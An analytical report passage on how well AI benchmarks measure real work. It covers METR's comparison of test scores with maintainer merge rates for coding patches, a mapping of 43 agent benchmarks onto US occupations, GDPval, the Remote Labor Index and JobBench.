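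Another of METR's choices biases the gap upward. Maintainers reviewed the patches that passed the tests, and METR counted every patch that failed them as rejected, so a patch could lose credit in human review but never gain any. This matters because OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found tests that reject correct repairs. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected valid work. The sample was small and not random, and the true share could be as high as 19%, but even then about 12 points of the gap would remain.

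So in 2024 and 2025, automatic scoring of this kind of work had a large bias in level as a measure of how often a first attempt was ready to use.

### Why the slope gap is weak

METR fitted a straight line through the five models' scores by release date. Judging by the number of patches that passed, test scores rose about 28 points a year. Adjusted merge rates rose about 18 points a year, which is 9.6 points slower. If those figures are right, the tests made progress look about 50% faster than it was.

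But this gap has a standard error of 5.5, so a 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points a year. At one end of that range, merge rates were rising slightly faster than test scores. The result also changes a good deal with the choice of data:

| Data | Level gap, points (standard error) | Slope gap, points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
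| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The level gap is positive in every row, but the slope gap reverses for scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers. Restricting the data to models that led the field at release removes one model, GPT-5, and cuts the slope gap by more than half. METR found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than the Claude models. Because it came out late in the period, its low merge rate pulls down the end of the maintainers' line. The low rate may reflect OpenAI's priorities in 2025 rather than how fast AI in general was improving.

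Without the adjustment for strict reviewers, the slope gap is 15.5 points a year, with a standard error of 4.6. A good part of this gap is an artefact, although it looks much more convincing than the adjusted one. Reviewers who reject 32% of good patches at random also shrink any improvement by 32%. With test scores rising 28 points a year, this would create a gap of 9 points even if the tests and the maintainers agreed completely about which code was good.

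The dates of the models cause further trouble. METR converted the scores to time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each task takes a person:

| Model | Released | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
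| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Between the first model and the last, the time horizon grew more than twelvefold when tests judged the code and fourfold when maintainers did. Most of that difference comes from the first step, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After that, the time horizon grew by a factor of 1.6 by tests and 1.3 by maintainers. Because the trend depends so much on one early model, another model from 2024 could easily have changed it. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling times is very wide, with the doubling time by tests anywhere from 158 months shorter than by maintainers to 2 months longer.

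### Did merge rates stop rising?

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same merge rates that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. It tests METR's rising line against two alternatives, a single jump followed by a plateau, and no change at all. The post fits each pattern to four of the five models and predicts the fifth, repeating this until every model has been left out once. Both alternatives predicted better than the rising line, with a typical miss (root-mean-square error) of 10.8 percentage points for the jump and 10 for no change, compared with 11.4 for the rising line.

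It is a fair warning against trusting METR's line, but five models are too few to support the opposite conclusion. Each merge rate has a sampling error of about 6 points. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out, the rising line has to be extrapolated eight months back from four models released close together, so its prediction is far off. Even if merge rates were really climbing by 12 points a year, "no change" would on average predict as well as the correct rising line, given these release dates and errors. The last four models also span only seven months, so they are weak evidence about a full year.

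METR's record of why maintainers rejected patches is another reason for doubt. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely moved, but many tasks went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. Because each merge decision is yes or no, models can get much closer to usable work before the merge rate rises.

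### One attempt, no feedback

METR doesn't claim the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch, and they reviewed patches for old issues instead of current ones.

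If prompting does fix these problems, merge rates could rise quickly without any new model. They could then rise faster than test scores, particularly on a benchmark where test scores are already near the maximum. The gap between the two slopes measured in 2024 and 2025 might therefore reverse a year later.

Reviewers' standards can also change. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests that maintainers flagged as AI "slop" rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Some maintainers gave concrete reasons, such as code that wouldn't build, while others objected to AI on principle or wrote only that a change looked like AI. This is why METR hid the source of each patch, although it admits that reviewers could sometimes guess. It also had the same people review old and new models' patches over the same period, so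 that a change in attitudes between 2024 and 2026 wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the models.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with 2026 models. The closest thing is FrontierCode, the coding benchmark that Artificial Analysis now includes in its index. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, built it. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a solution, and spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. Tests, other programs and a model grader then check each patch against those requirements.

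One task asks for a new function that prints every warning message in a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the patch would have passed an ordinary test. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the patch, because if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

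Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. It scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses only tests. The difference can't be attributed to grading, because the tasks are different and Cognition set out to make its own difficult. Scoring the same FrontierCode patches with only tests would isolate the grader's effect.

Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026) describes a huge acceleration on one tier of FrontierCode's tasks going into December 2025, just after the newest model METR studied came out. The newsletter was involved in the benchmark and gives no figures, but if its account is right, it hints that merge rates didn't stay flat for long.

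METR's work on developer productivity also suggests improvement. Its experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, and METR thought the gap between passing tests and mergeable code might help explain why. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, and its February 2026 progress report says that newer models appear to speed developers up, though it's hard to tell by how much. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small.

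In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in the coding tool Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), by Yining Hua of Harvard, found that the switch barely changed the share of developers' pull requests that projects merged. Five model upgrades that year brought no reliable increase either, though for three of them the comparison group had only 17 to 27 developers.

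Real-world merge rates are a poor substitute for METR's review, however. Developers can repair a weaker model's code before they submit it, or give a stronger model harder work. Merged code may also have had no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing that does happen.

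### What maintainers miss

Human reviewers also miss some failures. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Nine of them either produced no significant speedup or made the software slower. For this kind of work, timing the software is a better way to grade a change than having a maintainer read the code.

Evidence on whether merged AI code causes more trouble later is mixed. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days, found no higher maintenance burden per changed line for any of five agents. Barnett's measure, by contrast, doesn't adjust for size, so a fix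 to a small change counts the same as a fix to a large one. If Barnett's result applies to the patches in METR's study, some of the AI code that maintainers accepted was worse than the accepted human code, and the level gap is slightly too small.

### A narrow grader and a missing task

METR's comparisons show what tests overlook, but only on tasks that already have tests. They don't measure how models do on tasks that were left out of benchmarks because nobody had written tests for them. For the August study, METR chose issues whose original solutions came with many good tests, and it acknowledges that such issues may be more clearly defined than most programming work. SWE-bench also includes only issues with tests, so replacing those tests with human reviewers changes the scores but doesn't add the missing tasks.

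The two problems contribute separately to slope bias. Let a be the share of the target population that has tests. On that share, let t be the yearly gain measured by tests and h the yearly gain judged by people. Let m be the yearly gain, also judged by people, on the tasks without tests. The true rate is ah + (1 − a)m, while the benchmark shows t, so

slope bias = t − [ah + (1 − a)m] = (t − h) + (1 − a)(h − m).

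The first term, t − h, is the effect of a narrow grader. METR estimates it at 9.6 points a year, with the uncertainty described above. The second term is the effect of missing tasks, and neither study provides data on m.

That second term could be large. Suppose t is 28 and h is 18, close to METR's figures, and half of programming work has tests. If models gain 10 points a year on the other half, the total bias is 10 + 0.5 × (18 − 10) = 14 points a year. If they gain 38 points a year there, the second term is −10 and the bias disappears. Such fast progress on untested work seems unlikely, but METR's data don't rule it out.

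Maintainers could supply the missing figure, because they can review a patch without tests. They could judge patches for issues that ask for clearer documentation or a better-designed interface, for example. In METR's small 2025 experiment on its own code, maintainers took 3.5 minutes to review each attempt. At that rate, reviewing a few hundred attempts by old and new models would take a few days.

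## Forty-three agent benchmarks mapped onto the US labour market

Computer and mathematical jobs make up only 3.4% of US employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*, so a benchmark that tested every kind of programming would still leave out most paid work. In March 2026, Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford University published *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, which compares 43 agent benchmarks with the jobs people do. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that take several steps, often using tools such as a web browser. The 43 benchmarks include SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and GDPval, and contain 72,342 tasks in total.

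### How O\*NET divides up work

Benchmark builders and labor economists describe work differently, so the researchers needed a common vocabulary. They took it from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which organises work both by occupation and by activity.

The occupational side of the mapping uses O\*NET, which groups jobs into 23 families, such as management, legal work, and computer and mathematical work. These are divided into 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 1,016 specific occupations. O\*NET has detailed data on 923 of the specific occupations, including lists of the tasks each involves.

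The activity side groups similar tasks from different jobs. O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview* counts more than 19,000 task statements, which are grouped into over 2,000 detailed work activities, then 325 intermediate activities, then 41 generalized ones, such as "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". The 41 fall into four categories: information input, mental processes, work output, and interacting with others. A nurse and an accountant belong to different job families, but both spend time getting information.

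Wang's team calls the job families "domains" and the 41 activities "skills". O\*NET has a separate list of skills, such as speaking, but the team didn't use it.

### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about the study, says the researchers connected benchmark tasks to jobs by having a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, match each benchmark task to every relevant O\*NET task and activity. For example, one benchmark task is to "implement bubble sort", a basic method for putting a list in order. The model matched it to the task of writing and maintaining computer programs and the activity "Working with Computers".

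To save money, the team gave the model only a sample of each benchmark's tasks. They drew tasks in random batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost nothing to the range of work covered. They ended up using every task from most small benchmarks and about 300 from most large ones. The sample sizes in the paper's appendix add up to 10,288, so the model read about 14% of the 72,342 tasks. The researchers reshuffled each sample 500 times and found that the stopping point hardly depended on the order of the tasks. But reshuffling can't reveal rare kinds of work among the tasks they never drew.

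Three graduate students then checked about 20 examples from each benchmark. They agreed with the model's choice of domain 92% of the time and its choice of skill 93% of the time. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the students judged the model's answers instead of assigning their own, and it's easy to accept a plausible answer. Many of the disagreements involved ColBench and GAIA, whose instructions often leave the setting unclear. A request to build a music recommendation system, for example, could belong to media or to computing. ColBench supplied 860 of the sampled examples, more than any other benchmark, but the students checked only about 20 of them.

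An error rate of 7% or 8% is too low to explain a large concentration in one domain, but it matters for small domains. If a domain has 0.3% of the examples, the model could double that share by wrongly adding 0.3% of the rest.

A task's instructions also don't show which parts of the work a benchmark grades. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examines tasks from GDPval, OfficeQA Pro and APEX-SWE for required work that the grading doesn't check. If a task requires a calculation and a tactful email to a client, the mapping can count it as communication even if the grader checks only the number.

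### Where the effort goes

Computer and mathematical work has the largest count in the study's chart, with 8,622 of the 19,179 total, or 45%. Office and administrative support has 3,186 and management has 676. Many examples are counted more than once in the total because they belong to more than one domain.

The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports the study's figures for three domains that have few examples, although most of their work is digital. The table compares these figures with those for the two largest domains mentioned above and with official employment data.

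| Domain | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples | Share of US jobs, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | Not reported | 45% | 3.4% |
| Office and administrative support | Not reported | 17% | 11.8% |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The top two shares of examples come from the chart's counts, and the other three from the study's text. The two sources don't quite match, since management's 676 examples are 3.5% of the chart's total but its share in the text is 1.4%. One possible reason is that the researchers scaled each sample up to the full size of its benchmark, which would give large benchmarks more influence. Management is underrepresented by either figure.

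The mismatch is larger once pay is taken into account. US employers pay managers a total of $1,326 billion a year and computing workers $564 billion, by the study's estimates. The benchmarks have about 15 examples of computing work per billion dollars of pay and 0.5 examples of management work, a 30-fold difference.

The study gives computing's share of employment as 7.6%, and the project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, says the other 92.4% is in other fields. The official share for computing was only 3.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The study's chart shows 5.2 million computing workers, which is 7.6% of about 68 million people, but total US employment is over 150 million. The researchers probably left physical work out of their total.

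Benchmarks overrepresent computing whichever figure is used, about sixfold by the study's and 13-fold by the official one. The choice matters more for office work. Office and administrative support has 17% of the examples and 11.8% of all US jobs, so it looks slightly overrepresented. But if physical jobs are excluded, its 18.2 million workers would be up to 27% of the remaining workforce of 68 million, which would make it underrepresented.

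The label "digital" is also broad. The researchers asked Claude to classify each O\*NET task as either digital or physical, with no third option. Negotiating with a supplier or interviewing a job applicant isn't mainly physical work, so Claude may well classify it as digital even if the people meet face to face. The 88% for management is therefore not the share of managers' work that an agent could do alone at a computer. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, used a stricter filter for computer work that digital agents might assist with or automate. It kept 2,131 tasks, while the 2026 study counted 5,806 as computer-based.

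The computing total may include much work that isn't programming. By a rough count, about 15 of the 43 benchmarks focus on code or data science, and they supply around 3,500 of the 10,288 sampled examples. Even if the model assigned all of those to computing, about 5,100 of the 8,622 examples in the computing total would have to come from other benchmarks, such as tests of web browsing, unless the chart counts some examples more than once. In a web browsing test, an agent might change a customer's order on a website, which few people would call a computing job.

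### Two skills and the missing people

Examples are also concentrated in two of the 41 skills, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". The chart shows 6,840 examples for "Working with Computers". The category of interacting with others has very few, and several skills that involve managing people, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, have none.

The study compares this with employment shares of 3.1% for getting information and 2.4% for working with computers. The researchers appear to have divided each job among all 41 activities, probably according to how important O\*NET rates each one, so 2.4% is not the share of people who work with computers. An equal split would give every activity 1/41, or 2.4%.

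Importance ratings can't move the shares far from that, because they run only from 1 to 5, according to O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*. If the other 40 activities in a job average 3, an activity rated 5 gets 5 / (5 + 120), or 4% of the job, and one rated 1 gets 1 / (1 + 120), or 0.8%. Almost any set of benchmarks would look concentrated compared with a distribution this flat. The lack of examples about supervising people is better evidence of a gap, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers divided up the jobs.

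Many of the tasks also involve only a small part of a real job. Of the sampled tasks, 27.0% required a single skill, and 32.6% required four or more. Most belonged to more than one domain, but only 8.5% belonged to more than three.

### What coverage counts

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills. Coverage of 56.5% could sound as if benchmarks test more than half of all work, and the article about the study does describe it as a share of work activities. But the percentages match simple counts of categories:

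- 13 of 23 job families is 56.5%.
- 35 of 41 generalized activities is 85.4%.

GDPval has the broadest coverage of any single benchmark, and its figures fit the same pattern. It covers 11 of the 23 job families (47.8% of domains) and 24 of the 41 activities (58.5% of skills). The other 42 benchmarks add only two more job families but 11 more activities.

On this measure, a benchmark with one management task can cover the whole management family, from chief executives to restaurant managers. Coverage of the 1,016 specific occupations must be much lower. The measure also doesn't depend on the number of tasks in each family, so a thousand more coding tasks would leave it unchanged.

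The appendix has another set of coverage figures, which come from the reshuffling test. They compare the categories found before the stopping point with an estimate of how many the benchmark contains, so they don't measure the share of all job families it spans. A narrow benchmark scores high because a few tasks are enough to find everything in it. TravelPlanner, a benchmark about planning trips, gets 95.4% for domains, while GDPval gets 77.0%.

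*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) found lower coverage in a much larger collection. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24, none of them managerial or physical. Hudson classified each benchmark as a whole, by what it mainly measures, while Wang's team classified individual tasks. If one office task includes a message to a supervisor, Wang's method can count communication as covered.

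### Is easy grading the reason?

Wang's team attributes the concentration to developers favoring domains where they can easily write instructions and check results. That is plausible, but the team didn't test it. The researchers recorded each example's domain and skills and compared them with employment and pay, but they didn't record how each benchmark is graded or what the grading costs.

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model rate 17,951 O\*NET tasks on how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. Tasks that require a body score zero. The rest are scored from 0 to 100 by averaging eight ratings, including how easily someone can verify the result, whether software can simulate the setting, and whether the work leaves a product to inspect.

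Computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, office and administrative support 53.2, and business and financial work 50.4. Most of the ten highest-scoring occupations are clerical, led by data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks. If builders had chosen tasks in proportion to these scores and to the number of workers, office support would have about 3.3 times as many examples as computing. The actual ratio is 0.37, about a ninth of that. So ease of checking can't be the main reason computing has so many more examples than office work.

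It better explains the shortage of management tasks. Chief executives score low on the index because their work has subjective goals and is hard to simulate, even though they are highly exposed to language models by an older measure. Motivating a team has much the same problems. A benchmark for it would need people, or a convincing simulation of them, and someone to judge whether the team was better off.

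These scores are a language model's estimates, and verification is only one of the eight ratings. Two other models ranked occupations very similarly, with correlations of about 0.97, but models can make the same errors about a job. Nobody has yet compared the cost of grading a representative set of tasks from each job family.

Familiarity is one of several other possible explanations for the extra computing examples. The people who build agent benchmarks are mostly programmers, so they know what a realistic coding task looks like and can tell when a solution is wrong. Even TheAgentCompany's office tasks take place in a simulated software company. When Wang, Shao and colleagues wanted tasks from a wider range of jobs, they had to write some themselves, particularly in writing and design. They followed TheAgentCompany's format, in which a program checks each result, so such tasks had been left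 out for some reason other than a lack of automatic graders.

Programming also has unusually good public data, such as the open-source projects behind SWE-bench. Banks and law firms keep most comparable records private. Hudson explains that a bank may need a security assessment, supplier checks and a data-handling agreement before it can test a model on internal data, and that repeating this for every new model is hard to sustain. But the explanation based on data overlaps with the one based on grading, because a public code repository supplies both the task and the means of checking it.

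The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took with tools through the company's public programming interface, close to computing's 45% share of benchmark examples. Companies may be building tests for the work their customers want done. Customers may also be using agents for code because developers have trained and tested them on it, and people who use a programming interface are likely to be programmers already.

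Choosing tasks from O\*NET would avoid the bias toward familiar jobs, but not necessarily the bias toward tasks that are easy to grade. Rio Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) selected tasks systematically across occupations, including preparing budgets and tax returns, and had an AI system write the tests, run them and grade the results. They still included only capabilities that produce measurable outcomes.

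### From task counts to progress curves

In the bias formula, p is a task's chance of entering the dataset and r is how fast models improve at it. The mapping gives a rough estimate of how p varies between domains. The benchmarks have about 1,660 computing examples per million computing workers and 61 management examples per million managers, so p is about 27 times as high for computing if each worker's tasks count equally. A later section tests whether weighting by employment share can correct for this difference.

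But p also depends on how an index combines its benchmarks, which the counts don't show. The ECI uses one average score per benchmark, so 860 tasks from ColBench would count no more than nine tasks from another source. Only four of the 43 benchmarks (SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and TheAgentCompany) are also among the 39 in the ECI's 2025 tables. Wang's team left out single-step tests, such as the ECI's many question-and-answer benchmarks, but notes that they often cover small parts of the jobs that agent benchmarks miss.

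Weights can differ greatly from counts, as they do in Hudson's own index, which multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1 for each benchmark: how widely the top models' scores differ, what fraction of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark that separates the top models well (0.9) but has scores for few recent models (0.2), mostly the older ones among them (0.3), gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. Saturated tests get almost no weight, however many questions they contain. The second number favours benchmarks that are cheap to run, and Hudson acknowledges that a specialised test of legal compliance would lose weight because few developers report results on it.

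The mix of benchmarks can change quickly too. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), published four months after the mapping, introduces a business-case benchmark that links its questions to occupations including general managers and chief executives. The benchmark adds to the coverage of management, though analysing a business case is different from running a department. Frontier models averaged between 84% and 91% on the questions relevant to financial analysts, risk analysts, compensation analysts and supply chain managers.

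The mapping is even less informative about r. Wang's team did measure how well agents perform in different domains, using records of their attempts. The researchers divided each attempt into steps and found the largest number of steps at which agents still succeeded at a chosen rate. Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, even in software. Agents did relatively well at self-contained work and struggled to find information or coordinate with others, sometimes on simple tasks. But the records come from whichever models and agent software people had run on each benchmark, so a difference between two domains could reflect the choice of model. The data also lack results from successive models on the same tasks, so they can't show whether agents are improving faster at software than at coordination.

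## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: sampling tasks from paid work

Wang's team started with existing benchmarks and looked for the jobs they covered, while two projects from autumn 2025 started with paid work. For GDPval, OpenAI had experts in 44 occupations compare AI output with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed. Both projects paid people to judge AI's attempts, so the benchmarks can measure how fast AI improves at work that a program can't grade.

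### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs most of its workers, then took the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. This gave 44 occupations, one fewer than five per sector would give, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

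GDPval used GPT-4o to label each O\*NET task as digital or not, in order to find occupations that were mostly digital. It weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weight. An occupation could therefore qualify with 40% of its work away from a computer, but GDPval tests only the computer work.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. Each task went through about five human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results use a public subset of 220. This subset covers 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the researchers counted.

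### What the experts' verdicts measure

An expert in the relevant occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The experts could sometimes guess who or what had produced a piece. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts on the same work, H₁ and H₂, is 1 − |H₁ − H₂|. The figures given earlier, 71% between experts and 66% between experts and OpenAI's automated grader, use this measure.

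The five-point gap is more serious than it looks, because graders often agree by chance. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons (0.125² + 0.875²). Across the five models with published win rates, chance agreement averages about 59%, ignoring ties. Experts therefore agree with each other roughly 12 points more often than chance would predict, while the automated grader agrees with experts roughly 7 points more often.

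In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. They thought the model had done better in 23%, and called most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human's. If that sample was typical, about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable (39% plus 71% of the remaining 61%).

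Scores then rose quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February, counting wins and ties. GPT-5.4, released in March, reached 83%.

### Buying finished freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They left out physical work, such as local photography; work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking; and work that is hard to inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. For each of the 43 remaining categories, they advertised for freelancers willing to sell samples of past work.

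The Remote Labor Index team hired 358 freelancers, who supplied 550 projects at an average of $41 each. The team removed projects that were incomplete, required contact with the client or used formats its viewer couldn't display, and added a few dozen from other sources. The final 240 projects span 23 categories. The work itself took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633. In one of the longest projects, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features.

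Three evaluators compare each AI attempt with the freelancer's work and the client's brief. They judge whether the attempt meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work did and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The team had tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

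Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement was easy because almost all the AI work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.9% of attempts would also agree 94.4% of the time. The comparisons between two AI attempts are better evidence that the evaluators are consistent. Evaluators chose among three options in those comparisons and agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

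Bad work is also quick to reject. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so having three people judge each of the 240 projects takes about 137 hours in total and costs roughly $7,000 at $50 an hour. The equivalent estimate for GDPval was $100,000. Mazeika and colleagues expect their evaluators to agree less as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest that longer evaluations and more experienced judges could help.

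### From six projects to thirty-eight

The best system at launch, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results of the July 2026 update:

| Model | Projects passed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 4 | 1.7% |
| Manus (2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
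| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%. Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% is 35 successes out of 218, so Fable 5 appears to have passed three of the last 22 projects.

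Some of the rise since 2025 came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little relevant software. In the July tests, each model had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the spending limit was reached. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more per token, and $50 for the other two new models. Comparing those three with each other therefore measures progress between models better than comparing them with Manus.

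### Why similar models get such different scores

GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 71% of GDPval comparisons but passed only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. Stricter judging probably does not explain most of this gap, since both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a professional's finished product.

The type of work explains more. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, with text or office files as output, while RLI consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D work. RLI's judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI attempts, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One common failure was a video much shorter than the client had requested, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes included some audio editing and logos, as well as written reports and code for interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

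The available software probably lowered RLI scores too. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that the models used, so they had to use less capable alternatives. In one of the original setups, models had to generate videos with a separate AI model, so its weaknesses affected their videos.

RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length doesn't seem to be what makes them hard. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rate on RLI stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took people longer. Models can take minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder for AI, so it wouldn't measure progress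 on RLI well.

Sources disagree more about the role of instructions. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* argues that GDPval is easier because its prompts are detailed, while freelancers' briefs leave more out. Brand and Burnham, however, say that both benchmarks supply all the necessary information. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their usual length in an experiment, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. This suggests that detail matters, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between GDPval and RLI comes from instructions.

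### Work that people want to hand over

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selects tasks based on what workers want AI to do. It uses a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted an AI to take over each O\*NET task in their own job. The benchmark covers 35 occupations chosen for their high ratings and high total pay, and professionals helped develop its 130 tasks. In one task for reporters, the model compares several years of water-quality data with federal guidance and identifies the communities most at risk.

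People influenced which tasks JobBench includes, but a model grades the work. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains, and a model gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. Li and colleagues compared their cheap grader, Grok 4.1 Fast, with Claude Opus 4.5. The average scores differed by no more than 0.7 points, and the cost of grading one full run fell from about $40 to $2. This shows that the cheap grader can replace the expensive one, but it doesn't show that either would agree with a human expert.

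JobBench also excludes some of the work that is hardest for AI. The researchers ran several agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents together satisfied more than 90% of its rubric. This removes impossible or badly written criteria, but also valid ones that no current model can meet.

Its results are unusually good for measuring a trend, because the researchers ran old and new models on the same tasks with the same grader. On the harder half of the tasks, using the coding tool Claude Code, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) scored 21.9%, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 32.3%, and Opus 4.7 (April 2026) scored 45.9%. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.7, scores rose by 18 points on computing tasks, 24 on management and 32 on office administration. Scores on computing tasks therefore didn't rise fastest, although each of these figures is based on only a few tasks.

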